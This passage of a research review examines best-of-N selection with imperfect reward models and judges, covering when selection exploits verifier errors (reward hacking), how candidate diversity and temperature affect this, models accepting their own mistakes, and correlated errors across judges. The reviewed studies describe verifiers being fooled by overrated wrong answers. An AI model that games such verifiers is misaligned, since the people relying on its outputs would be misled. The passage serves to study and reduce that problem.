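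It also shows how diversity could do harm without making wrong answers more common. Suppose that more varied wording doubles both spreads, from 1 and 1.25 to 2 and 2.5, while the gap between the means stays at 1. The crossover then drops from about 3,000 to about 7. In the earlier model, doubling both spreads doubled the gain because one of them was a spread of true quality. Here, all correct answers are equally good, and so are all wrong ones, so any variation in score within either group is verifier error. If the gap doubled as well, the ranking of the answers would be the same as before, and so would the accuracy at every N.

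### Scores from real reward models

To see which phases occur in practice, Yano and colleagues used 2,878 problem-model pairs, each with 10,000 answers. The answers came from data released by Brown and colleagues and covered mathematics, formal proofs and competitive programming. Six reward models scored the answers.

Yano and colleagues report the mean and variance of each reward model's scores on three sets of mathematics answers, giving 18 combinations. Correct answers had the higher mean in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involve Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B. Across all individual problems, 71% met both conditions for a rise followed by a fall.

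That figure overstates the danger at any realistic N. The formula gives a crossover at about 22 candidates when applied to the averages for the reward model RAMO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But for another reward model, on answers by the model Pythia-12B to MATH problems, the variances are 19 and 20 and the crossover is above 10^300, so a slightly larger variance among wrong answers has no practical effect.

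Many of these scores also don't fit a bell curve well. In nine of the 12 combinations with answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both correct and wrong answers had a long tail of low scores. A wrong answer with a very low score adds to the variance but is never selected, so a larger variance does not necessarily mean more wrong answers at the top. In a statistical test of RAMO's scores on the Pythia-12B answers, the scores were consistent with a bell curve in 47% of cases for correct answers but only about 5% for wrong ones.

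The accuracy figures are less alarming than the variances. With the 8-billion-parameter Qwen version of the Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192. Accuracy fell from 15.7% to 4.9% on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, but gains on other problems more than made up for this. Yano and colleagues use their estimate of n* to decide when to stop sampling.

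Gui and colleagues also found few declines. They tested 13 reward models on five tasks, using a public collection with 32 answers per prompt from each of four models. For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they checked whether the four highest-scoring answers out of 32 were correct less often than the average answer. This happened in six combinations, all on MBPP+, a set of programming tasks. One of the six showed a clear rise and fall, with accuracy peaking at two candidates and dropping 5.9 percentage points by 32. In three others, selection did harm from the second candidate on, and accuracy ended 8 to 17 points below that of a single answer. In a separate test with 256 answers per mathematics problem, none of four reward models showed a clear decline when given both the question and the answer.

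These results cannot rule out failures at larger N. Together, the two studies suggest that wrong answers often have more variable scores, but that on most tasks this does not reduce accuracy at the values of N developers are likely to use. Code looks like the main exception in Gui and colleagues' data.

### A guarantee that ignores the shape of the tail

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, take a different approach and make no assumption about tails or independence. They assume only that true quality and proxy score both lie in a fixed range, and that the verifier's mean squared error over the model's own answers is ε². Their bound concerns the shortfall, which is how much worse best-of-N does than some better way of answering. If scores run from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and a logarithm, the shortfall is at most about

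C/N + ε√N

C measures how rarely the model writes the kind of answer that the better method would give. Huang and colleagues call it a coverage coefficient, but it is a ratio of probabilities, not the chance that a pool contains a correct answer. If the better method draws only from the model's own correct answers, C is 1 divided by the chance that a single draft is correct. For a model that is right 2% of the time, C is 50.

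The term C/N shrinks as the number of candidates N grows, because a good answer is more likely to appear. The term ε√N grows, because the pool is also more likely to contain an answer that the verifier badly overrates. Huang and colleagues prove that for any N there are cases in which best-of-N falls short by about ε√N, so the growth is not just an artefact of the method. These are worst cases, and the bound does not predict how an ordinary verifier will behave.

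A wider pool can change both C and ε. Suppose, as an invented example, that it raises the share of correct drafts from 2% to 4%, which halves C to 25, and doubles ε from 0.02 to 0.04. At N = 100, the bound is 0.65 for the wider pool and 0.70 for the narrow one. At N = 400, it is 0.86 for the wider pool and 0.53 for the narrow one. If each pool uses its best N, the bound depends on C × ε². Halving C therefore offsets a doubling of the mean squared error, ε², but not a doubling of ε, which quadruples the mean squared error.

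Huang and colleagues' experiments show how much the outcome depends on the verifier. They had the model Phi-3-Mini answer GSM8K problems and used each of four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers per problem. Compared with a single answer, accuracy fell by 5.6% with the smallest reward model and rose by 4.1%, 12.1% and 13.1% with the other three. The answers came from the same pool, so the spread of true quality was identical and only the reward models' errors differed. Huang and colleagues also propose a more pessimistic selection rule that limits the damage when there are many candidates.

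### From spread to diversity

For a given distribution of candidates, each of these theorems describes what happens as N grows or as the errors change shape. None varies diversity directly, so any conclusion about diversity requires a further assumption about how a more varied pool changes average quality, the two spreads, or the link between errors and quality.

The simplest case is a pool with duplicates. If 16 candidates consist of four different answers with four copies each, the system is choosing among only four. In the bell-curve model with sd(V) = 1 and sd(E) = 0.5, the gain is 0.92 and the overestimate is 0.23, compared with 1.58 and 0.39 for 16 different answers. Replacing the copies with new answers of the same kind raises both by the same proportion, as a larger N would, so this sort of diversity adds no new type of risk.

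A wider pool is more worrying when it reaches a blind spot in the verifier that the narrow pool almost never touched. Gui and colleagues prove that if quality runs from 0 to 1, a fault confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average quality of the winner among N candidates by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N. With 16 candidates, a fault in the top 0.1% can lower that average by at most 0.016. If new prompts make the same kind of wrong answer 20 times as common, so that the fault covers the top 2%, the limit rises to 0.28 even though the verifier and N are unchanged.

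Deliberate variety can also violate the theorems' shared assumption that all candidates are independent draws from one distribution. This happens when a system uses a different prompt for each candidate or tells the model to avoid its earlier answers. The formulas can then still serve as approximations, but their exact thresholds no longer apply.

A direct test would use a more reliable method than the verifier to measure the true quality of every candidate in a narrow pool and a wide one. This would reveal the averages and both spreads. The test would also need enough candidates to show how often the highest-scoring answers in each pool are wrong, because most of the damage in these models comes from the upper tail.

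## What happens when variety rises and the number of candidates stays fixed?

The two experiments closest to this question had opposite results. The verifier's picks got worse when researchers raised the temperature to make the candidates more varied, but got better when researchers divided the same number of candidates among several ways of solving each problem. Both experiments used mathematics problems with known answers, so the researchers could check every pick.

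### Raising the temperature

In *Fixing the Broken Compass*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) had the language models Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B answer problems from MATH-500. They used two Skywork models, an outcome reward model and a process reward model, to choose among the answers. For comparison, they also recorded coverage and the accuracy of majority voting, which picks the most common final answer without a verifier.

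As the temperature rose, the accuracy of best-of-N fell steadily for both language models. Coverage and the accuracy of majority voting stayed about level until the temperature passed roughly 0.9. Up to that point, the pools contained correct answers about as often as before, so the extra failures arose when the verifier chose among the candidates.

To see what had changed, Li and colleagues drew 16 answers to each of 200 problems and measured the entropy of the wrong ones, which is higher when the mistakes are more varied. Entropy rose with temperature for both models, so the verifier had a wider variety of mistakes to judge at higher temperatures. The number of problems with at least one correct answer did not rise.

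Small differences between two temperatures could easily be due to chance, because repeated runs vary a lot. In five runs of best-of-N with the same settings, using Qwen2.5-3B and the process reward model, accuracy ranged from 61% to 70%. A steady decline that appears in two language models is harder to attribute to chance.

Li and colleagues also varied the shape of a tree search. Monte Carlo tree search builds solutions step by step and uses the scores so far to decide which partial solution to extend next. The width of the tree is the number of alternative next steps at each point, and the depth is the number of steps in the longest path. Accuracy was best at a width of 5 and worse in wider trees, and the best depths were 3 or 5. A higher exploration weight makes the search spend more time on uncertain branches. Raising this weight from 0.1, the value in the main experiments, to 10 also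 lowered accuracy.

The researchers interpret all of these results as harm from too much diversity. The temperature experiment is a cleaner test of this than the tree results, which have other possible explanations. A wider tree leaves fewer attempts for each branch unless the total number of attempts also grows, and the reward model's scores influence which candidates the search produces.

### Rare wrong answers with high scores

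For each problem, Li and colleagues then took the wrong solution that the verifier scored highest and counted how often its final answer appeared among all the samples. On most problems it appeared fewer than five times, and common wrong answers rarely got the top score. They call this an "inverse long-tail phenomenon" and suspect that these rare answers were also scarce in the reward models' training data. Their own selection method adds up the scores of all candidates that share a final answer, so that a rare answer can't be selected because of one high score.

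The count alone does not prove that the verifier favours rare mistakes. Suppose 40 of 128 samples are wrong, with one wrong answer appearing 20 times and 20 others appearing once each. If the scores were random, the top-scored wrong sample would be a one-off answer half of the time. On easy problems, nearly every wrong answer is rare because few samples are wrong. A proper test would compare the rarity of top-scored wrong answers with that of wrong answers in general.

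Li and colleagues sorted the problems by difficulty, measured by how many of ten trial answers Qwen2.5-3B got right, and then selected from 128 answers to each problem.

| | Majority voting | Best-of-128, outcome reward model | Best-of-128, process reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 163 easiest problems (at least 9 of 10 right) | 98.8% | 99.4% | 88.3% |
| 133 hardest problems (at most 1 of 10 right) | 5.3% | 17.3% | 21.8% |
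| All 500 problems | 65.4% | 67.8% | 62.2% |

On the easiest problems, where the language model got at least 90% of its trial answers right, the process reward model picked a wrong answer about 12% of the time. Picking at random would probably have done better. This is good evidence of exploitation, because a verifier that merely failed to tell right answers from wrong ones would do no worse than random. The outcome reward model doesn't show this problem on these questions.

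The same process reward model did best on the hardest problems. A preference for unusual answers could explain both results. An unusual answer is almost certainly a mistake when the usual one is right, but any correct answer must be unusual when the usual one is wrong. If this explanation holds, more variety would tend to hurt on problems that the generating model solves reliably and help on those it usually fails.

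### Four approaches instead of one

Lee and colleagues directly tested the effect of using distinct approaches. GPT-5.2 wrote four plans for each problem. The researchers kept a plan if a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reached the right answer with it at least once in eight attempts. They kept a problem if at least three different plans survived, which left 469 problems from the MATH training set.

Three language models then wrote solutions that followed the plans. Lee and colleagues built pools of 4, 8 or 16 of these solutions, split equally among one, two or four plans. They chose the plans at random, so the number of plans in a pool did not affect the average quality of its solutions. The verifier, the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, scored each step of a solution, and the lowest step score was the solution's overall score.

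Going from one plan to four raised best-of-N accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points, depending on the language model and pool size. Majority voting gained up to 12 points. The table shows the results for pools of 16. The last column, coverage minus best-of-16 accuracy, is the share of problems where the pool contained a correct answer but the verifier chose a wrong one.

| Language model | Plans | Coverage | Majority voting | Best-of-16 | Correct answer missed |
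|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1 | 81.7% | 58.1% | 67.0% | 14.7% |
| | 4 | 86.2% | 64.9% | 72.7% | 13.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1 | 69.3% | 45.0% | 46.5% | 22.8% |
| | 4 | 77.0% | 57.4% | 54.9% | 22.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1 | 83.9% | 65.2% | 72.6% | 11.3% |
| | 4 | 89.2% | 71.6% | 78.8% | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, own plans | 1 | 84.6% | 67.4% | 74.6% | 10.0% |
| | 4 | 86.7% | 69.8% | 75.8% | 10.9% |

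With the plans from GPT-5.2, the share of missed correct answers barely changed, by between −1.2 and +0.8 points across the three models and three pool sizes. That is a fairly good result for the verifier, because the problems that only the more varied pools cover probably have few correct candidates, which makes a wrong pick more likely.

The benefit shrank when GPT-4o-mini wrote its own plans, as it would have to in ordinary use. In pools of 16, coverage rose by 2.1 points, but best-of-16 accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, a gain that was not statistically significant. The share of missed correct answers rose at all three pool sizes, by 0.6 to 1.0 points. These changes are small, but they suggest that verifier mistakes offset part of the potential gain from the extra variety.

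The model also has to be able to carry out a new approach. In a related experiment, Lee and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B to solve each problem in three different ways and another to write up a single method in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 points more accurate than the second on problems where Qwen3-4B could already follow the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where only a stronger model could follow them, the difference was 3.5 points, with a confidence interval that included zero.

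### Insurance against a bad approach

Solutions drawn from four plans can cover more problems than the same number drawn from one, even though the average solution is no better. Suppose approach A gives a correct solution 80% of the time and approach B 20% of the time, and nobody knows which is better. If a pool of four solutions uses one randomly chosen approach, its coverage is 99.8% with A and 59% with B, or 79% on average. A pool with two solutions from each approach has a coverage of 97%. The average solution is correct half of the time in both cases. Mixing helps because solutions that share an approach tend to fail together.

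The same reasoning applies to blind spots. Suppose another 20% of the solutions that use approach B contain a mistake that leads the verifier to score them above every correct solution.

| | One approach, chosen at random | Two solutions from each approach |
|---|---|---|
| Average solution correct | 50% | 50% |
| Coverage | 79% | 97% |
| Pool contains the overrated mistake | 30% | 36% |
| Best-of-4 picks a correct solution | 64% | 63% |

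Here the mixed pool has much higher coverage, but the blind spot cancels the entire gain. Lee and colleagues' results were therefore not inevitable. When approaches have equal average quality, mixing them does not lower coverage on average, but an imperfect verifier's selections could still get better or worse.

The narrow pools in the experiment used a plan chosen at random, which might be a poor one. In the example, if approach A were known to be better, using it for all four solutions would give a coverage of 99.8%, higher than the mixed pool's. The results therefore support variety as protection against choosing a poor approach when nobody knows which will work. They do not show that four plans beat ordinary repeated sampling, in which the model picks its own approach each time.

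### Varied prompts and a lenient test

Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this insurance effect for varied prompts. The benefit grows with the number of attempts and with how much the chance of failure differs between prompts, and shrinks if the new prompts make single attempts worse. They illustrate the trade-off by adding five kinds of text to a prompt, including ideas for baking flavors and a word-for-word repetition of the question. With 40 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini, coverage was highest when the added text contained ideas for solving the problem. Unrelated ideas and plain repetition either failed to improve coverage or reduced it.

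With 100 solutions per problem, drawing ideas from four models raised coverage from 73% to 79% on MATH and from 78.5% to 87% on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in many subjects. These figures assume a perfect verifier.

Wang and colleagues also report that varied prompts still helped with an imperfect verifier, when GPT-4o-mini judged its own answers. But the criteria for success were lenient in both mathematics and programming. For mathematics, the model scored every solution, and a problem counted as solved if any of the ten highest-scoring solutions was correct, even if a wrong one ranked first. For programming, the model wrote ten unit tests, and a program counted as correct if it passed at least one. A faulty program that passed a weak test would therefore count as a success, although accepting such a program is the kind of mistake that exploitation involves.

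Their supporting theorem has the same limitation. Suppose a pool has 100 solutions, the judge's errors are independent, and the best correct solution's true score is higher than every wrong one's by at least four times the spread of those errors. The theorem then shows that this solution has at most about an 18% chance of missing the top ten. For first place, the same formula gives a limit above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the judge's errors follow the same distribution for every solution, so it doesn't cover cases where unusual solutions are harder to judge.

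Varied prompts brought no consistent gain with majority voting. Wang and colleagues point out that with enough samples, voting always returns the model's most likely answer. Variety helps only if it makes the correct answer more common than every wrong one. Lee and colleagues' plans apparently did this quite often, perhaps because they had checked that each plan could lead to the right answer. Solutions that follow different working plans still agree when they are correct, but are less likely to share a mistake.

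### What pass@k leaves out

Many studies of diversity report pass@k, the usual name for coverage with k candidates. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, describe a method that improves it considerably. They sample a large pool of answers and keep a small, varied subset. To compare answers, they average the language model's internal activations over each one, which gives a list of numbers, h. The novelty of a new answer is

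hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where the matrix Σ summarises the answers already chosen. An answer that resembles them gets a low value, and the method always adds the answer with the highest one. For Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, this improved the average number of answers needed to find a correct one by more than 50% on four sets of tasks, including MATH and GSM8K.

Pass@k cannot detect exploitation because it doesn't depend on which answer a verifier would choose. It stays the same if an obviously wrong answer is replaced by one that would fool most verifiers. In the positive-numbers example, the narrow pool and pool B have the same pass@k, although the system submitted a correct program less often with pool B.

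One of Tuyls and colleagues' experiments does use an imperfect check. They applied the method to protein design, where testing a candidate properly requires laboratory work. They instead used a program that predicts a protein's structure, and counted a protein as plausible if both of the program's confidence scores were above 0.8. Random selection needed 240 proteins on average to find a plausible one, and the novelty method needed 6.7. Without laboratory tests, we can't tell whether the novelty method finds workable proteins 36 times as fast or whether some of its finds are unusual proteins that the program overrates. Tuyls and colleagues describe the result as preliminary, and list exploring without reliable rewards, while avoiding reward hacking, as a problem for future work.

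### Why the results might differ

The most natural explanation for the conflict is that the studies added different kinds of variety. A higher temperature adds randomness even in the middle of a calculation, so it can produce new mistakes without new ideas. A different plan changes the method without making its execution less careful. Consistent with this, coverage stayed level in Li and colleagues' temperature experiment but rose with the number of plans in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Tuyls and colleagues' novelty method also improved on random selection with every way of sampling they tried except a high temperature of 1.5. They suspect that incoherent answers look novel without being more likely to be correct. However, Wang and colleagues found that higher temperatures generally raised GPT-4o-mini's coverage on HumanEval, so temperature can produce useful variety on some tasks.

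The verifiers also differed in how they compared with majority voting. Li and colleagues' process reward model did worse than voting on MATH-500, as the table above shows, but better on the easier GSM8K problems (87.8% against 83.2%). Lee and colleagues' verifier beat voting by 7 to 9 points for two of their three language models in pools of 16. For the third and weakest, Llama-3.2-3B, the verifier was 1.5 points ahead of voting with one plan but 2.5 points behind with four, even though this experiment was the most favourable to variety.

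The studies also differ in how hard their problems were. About a third of MATH-500 was easy for Qwen2.5-3B, and variety can add little to coverage on problems that a model nearly always solves. Lee and colleagues removed problems with very short solutions and kept only those with several workable approaches. Tuyls and colleagues found that their novelty method helped most on the hardest questions.

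The published results don't show which of these explanations is right, because the two experiments differ in all of these respects. An experiment that varied both temperature and approach, while keeping the verifier and problems the same, would at least show whether the kind of variety matters.

### Exploitation or a harder sorting problem?

A drop in average quality may also explain the decline at higher temperatures. Lee and colleagues kept average quality constant, but raising the temperature can lower it, even when results for coverage and majority voting stay level. Suppose 60% of a model's answers to a problem are correct at a low temperature and 40% at a high one, and no two wrong answers agree. The verifier's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centered at 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones.

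| Pool of 16 answers | 60% correct | 40% correct |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | over 99% | over 99% |
| Majority voting | over 99% | over 99% |
| Best-of-16 | about 91% | about 80% |

This reproduces the pattern that Li and colleagues found. There are more wrong answers, so there are more chances for one to score highly by luck, although no wrong answer is any better at fooling the verifier than before. When a wrong answer wins this way, it still counts as exploitation, because the verifier overrated it. But the higher temperature has not led the model to a new kind of error that the verifier misses, and a developer could undo the damage by restoring the share of correct answers.

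To separate the two causes, a test would start by comparing three selections from the same pool: a random pick, the verifier's pick and a perfect verifier's pick. The random pick measures average quality, and the perfect verifier's pick measures coverage. If the perfect verifier also does worse with the more varied pool, some of the loss comes from pools that contain no correct answer rather than from the verifier. If the verifier does worse than the random pick, it must be favouring wrong answers, as the process reward model seems to have done on the easiest problems.

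The next step is to match the pools for quality on each problem. For instance, the researchers could build two pools for each problem, one sampled at the low temperature and one at the high temperature, each with eight correct and eight wrong answers. If best-of-16 did equally well on both, the original decline came from the larger number of wrong answers. If it still did worse on the high-temperature pools, the verifier was worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones in those pools.

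Swapping half of each pool would then show why. Combining correct answers from the low temperature with wrong answers from the high one tests whether the new mistakes are more convincing. The opposite combination tests whether the verifier underrates correct answers that look unusual. Matching only the overall average, as Lee and colleagues did, is not enough, because a pool built on one plan may be nearly all correct or nearly all wrong, while a mixed pool is usually in between.

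The test needs no new kind of data, because the correct answers to MATH problems are known and the reward models can score any pool. It would work only for problems where the model produces enough correct and enough wrong answers at both temperatures. That would exclude many of the easiest problems, where the process reward model's mistakes were most striking, unless the researchers drew far more samples or used pools with only one or two wrong answers.

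## Which wrong candidates does a verifier fail to catch?

If verifiers mainly misjudge candidates unlike their training data, a more diverse pool is riskier. But verifiers also share mistakes with the models they judge, especially when a model verifies its own candidates, so candidates from other models may be easier to check. There is good evidence for both effects.

### Robots that plan against a learned scorer

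The most detailed evidence on unfamiliar candidates comes from *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), which studied simulated robots that search for movements a verifier scores highly. The verifier was a small neural network trained on pairs of short recordings of the robot. A person or a program had marked the better recording in each pair.

The robot starts with a policy that imitates recorded behaviour. At each step, it adds random noise to the policy's plan to create 256 candidate plans. It averages these, giving more weight to those that score higher, and carries out the first action of the average plan before planning again. In a hard search, nearly all the weight goes to the top-scoring plan, so the search amounts to best-of-256. In a gentle search, the weights are more even. An exact simulator predicts the result of each plan, so prediction errors cannot explain the failures.

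The table shows the true return, the total reward the robot actually earned. The synthetic labels came from a program that ranked the recordings by true reward, with some deliberate errors.

| Task and labels | Imitation alone | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search, perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopping, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
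| Opening a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 2,000 synthetic labels | 898 | 899 | 948 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Sliding a plate, 2,000 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 977 | 319 | 1,139 |

With the human labels, hard search never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although imitation alone opened it every time. More labels made hard search safe for the drawer but not for the plate. The hopping robot is a special case because its plans cover only 20 steps, so even a perfect verifier can favour movements that make the robot fall later.

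### How misleading the scores can be

Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on the damage. The apparent gain is how far the chosen plan's score exceeds the average score of all the candidates, and the true gain is the same difference in true quality. The two can differ by at most

error spread × distance moved

The distance moved is 0 for a random pick and √(N − 1) for picking the best of N candidates. Picking the best gives a distance of about 3.9 for 16 candidates and 16 for 256. Averaging the best four of 16 reduces the distance from 3.9 to 1.7.

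The limit is a worst case, and typical overrating can be much smaller. In the earlier bell-curve pool, with a quality spread of 1 and an error spread of 0.5, the verifier overrates the winner of 16 by 0.39 on average, while the limit is 1.94. The winner typically scores about 1.98 above average, so a true gain of at least 0.04 is still guaranteed. With 256 candidates, the winner scores about 3.2 above average but the limit is 8.0, so the scores no longer rule out a large loss. If the error spread is at least as large as the spread of the scores, no selection method can guarantee a gain.

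A second result applies to verifiers that score a plan as a weighted sum of known features. The number of labels needed to guarantee a gain from such a verifier grows in proportion to the ratio of the candidates' variance to the labelled recordings' variance, measured in the direction where that ratio is largest. If the candidates' spread doubles in a direction that the labels barely covered, the number can quadruple.

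But the number of labels required also falls as the variance of the scores rises. If the candidates spread out evenly in all directions, the two effects cancel and the robot needs no more labels than before. In this model, greater variety requires more labels when the candidates vary in directions that the existing labels don't cover.

### Good accuracy on the wrong comparisons

Developers usually check a verifier on labelled pairs kept out of its training. The drawer verifier with 500 synthetic labels ranked 88% of such pairs correctly, but its scores barely correlated with true return across the robot's own candidate plans (0.07). By contrast, the hopping robot's verifier correlated better with true reward across the candidate plans (0.66) than on single steps of the labelled recordings (0.08).

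In the recorded drawer failures, the verifier trained on synthetic labels led the arm into a corner of the workspace that never appears in the labelled recordings. The verifier seems to have misjudged these candidates because they were unfamiliar. When Bakshi and Bose took half of the labels from the robot's own searches, keeping the total at 500, hard search scored 834 instead of 504, which supports this explanation.

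The failure with human labels seems to have a different cause. The verifier trained on them had the best held-out accuracy, at 97%, but with it the robot pulled about 10 centimetres short of the drawer handle. The person who labelled the 300 pairs could not choose a winner in 55 of them. When Bakshi and Bose ranked all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. It did equally well when they left out 55 random pairs, but never opened the drawer when they left out the 55 that the labeller could not decide.

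The verifier apparently needed the close comparisons because the robot has to choose among 256 slight variations of one plan. A narrower pool would not obviously help, since its candidates would be even more alike.

### When best-of-N failed, and when search was safe

Bakshi and Bose also tested best-of-N directly, with candidates that were noisy copies of the imitation policy's next action. A single noisy action earned 755 on the drawer task and 878 on the plate task. With a verifier trained on 500 comparisons, best-of-16 earned only 530 on the drawer task and 375 on the plate task. On the plate task, best-of-N was already worse than a single noisy action at N = 4. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat a single noisy action at every N they tried.

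On one task, in which a robot had to reach a window handle and open the window, search never hurt performance. The robot scored 295 without search and between 375 and 392 with hard search, regardless of the number of labels. Most of the situations it met were outside the labelled data even without search, so unfamiliar candidates do not always mislead a verifier. Adding noise to a plan lowered its true return by only 0.33 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.7 to 2.2 on the other tasks, and selection more than made up for this loss.

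None of these experiments was designed mainly to compare narrow and wide pools. Bakshi and Bose did repeat some runs with different amounts of noise, which changes how varied the candidates are. Hard search still lowered returns, except on the running task with less noise, so a narrower pool removed the harm in only one case. The experiments also used small verifiers with at most 2,000 labels, and usually 10 or 20 runs per setting.

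### Models that accept their own mistakes

Verifiers trained on the same labels can make the same mistakes, so training several does not necessarily expose their errors. Bakshi and Bose trained five and found that, because they shared many mistakes, the disagreement among them understated the error spread by a factor of up to 2.8. Language models also share mistakes, most of all when a model judges its own answers.

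Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested six models that answer questions about medical images. When the models checked their own answers, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average. The models could simply have been lenient towards all answers, so the researchers had each model judge the wrong answers of all six without telling it which model had written them. They collected 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers.

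They then estimated how much more readily each model accepted its own mistakes than other models' mistakes, adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. The estimates are odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The last column converts each ratio to a percentage, assuming the model has a 50% chance of accepting another model's mistake.

| Judge | Odds ratio for own mistakes (95% interval) | Chance of accepting its own mistake |
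|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 (2.06–2.62) | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 (2.11–2.67) | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 (2.81–3.58) | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 (3.63–5.25) | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 (4.68–6.19) | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 (7.37–9.87) | 90% |

Models accept their own wrong answers partly because they favor their own answers in general, right or wrong. In a smaller test with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, all six models accepted their own correct answers more often than other models' correct answers. On average, this preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but the difference varied greatly between models. The preference was 26 points stronger for wrong answers with Gemma-4 and 7 points weaker with Phi-4.

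When a model solved the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79% of cases, so seeing the proposed answer does not explain most of the problem either. A judge that would make the same mistake itself is unlikely to notice it. The figures may be unusually high, because in a comparison of five models, false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points more common for medical images than for general ones.

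Text-only models show a similar weakness. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites a study by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors. The models caught the same errors when the text came from an outside source, so they apparently knew enough to spot them. Han concludes that developers should measure a verifier's error rate on mistakes made by the model it will judge, since testing it on other mistakes could greatly underestimate that rate.

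### Does a different model family help?

A developer could avoid having a model judge its own answers by choosing a verifier from another family of models, such as Llama for answers by Qwen. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared these options using 37 models and nine sets of tasks. They measured how much more often accepted answers were correct than answers in general. This gain was smallest when models judged their own answers and usually largest when the verifier came from another family. It also shrank as the verifier's own answers to the tasks became more similar to those it was judging.

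When used as verifiers, models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more of the wrong answers from their own family and slightly fewer of those from other families.

Some of the advantage of judging across families may come from differences in ability. The Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were among the strongest, so the other families they judged were often weaker. Weaker models leave more room for improvement, and their errors may be easier to spot. Jin and colleagues account for such differences, but they compare a model's own mistakes with all other models' mistakes, which does not isolate the effect of family.

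Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, found that two models make the same mistake about as often whether they come from the same family or different ones. They gave 15 models from five families the same true and false claims, and read each model's verdict from its answer or from a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations. They used two types of probe to compare families.

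| | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between errors, first probe type | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| False claims that both accept, first probe type | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Correlation between errors, second probe type | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| False claims that both accept, second probe type | 8.4% | 8.9% |

The errors were less correlated across families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted barely changed. If the two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, that share is

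p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each model accepts 20% of false claims. Both would accept 4% of false claims even if their errors were independent, 8.2% if the errors had a correlation of 0.26, and 9.8% if the correlation were 0.36. If the correlation stayed at 0.36 but both error rates fell to 15%, the share would be 6.8%. A more accurate verifier from the same family can therefore be a better choice than a less accurate one from another family. Individual pairs of models also varied far more than families did, from 0.5% to 29%.

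These findings can be reconciled because Jin and colleagues had judges assess answers the judges had written, while Gorbett and colleagues used fixed claims that none of the models had written. Gorbett and colleagues note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's answers. Together, the studies give developers good reason not to let a model judge its own candidates, but only weak reason to expect that merely choosing a judge from a different model family will help much.

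### When several judges make the same mistake

Shared mistakes also limit what a panel of judges can catch. In Iyengar's data, a randomly chosen judge accepted about 51% of the 11,015 wrong answers to MATH-500. If eight judges with that error rate made independent mistakes, at least six would accept the same wrong answer about 15% of the time. This actually happened for a third of the wrong answers.

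Iyengar then replaced one random judge's verdict with the majority of nine verdicts. On MATH-500, this raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones, so the submitted answers barely improved. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter, and with 64 candidates, the share of questions answered correctly rose by 4.8 points. A majority vote amplifies the more common verdict, so it helps only if most judges reject the typical wrong answer.

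Han describes the same limit for a system that returns an answer only if it passes every one of several checks. Suppose half of the candidates are correct and always pass, and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be correct. With a correlation of 0.3 between checks, this falls to 95.3%, because wrong answers that pass the early checks are more likely to pass the later ones. If a tenth of the wrong answers always pass, at most 91% of the returned answers can be correct, however many checks the system adds.

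### What a second model adds to the pool

Drawing candidates from several models is also a popular way to make a pool more varied. How much this helps depends on whether one model can solve problems that another cannot. Iyengar measured this on MATH and CodeContests and found that models mostly fail on the same problems. The estimated correlation between two models' solve rates ranged from 0.67 to 0.96.

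Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, a typical pair, each solved the same 38 of 128 MATH problems less than 5% of the time. If the two models failed independently, the gain from mixing them would be about 5 percentage points, but it was 1.6. Software agents built by different teams also fail on some of the same tasks. All 175 systems submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, failed on the same 26.

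This overlap reduces the benefit of mixing models, but it does not by itself increase exploitation. Whether exploitation increases depends on how the verifier scores the second model's wrong answers.

### Stronger models make more convincing mistakes

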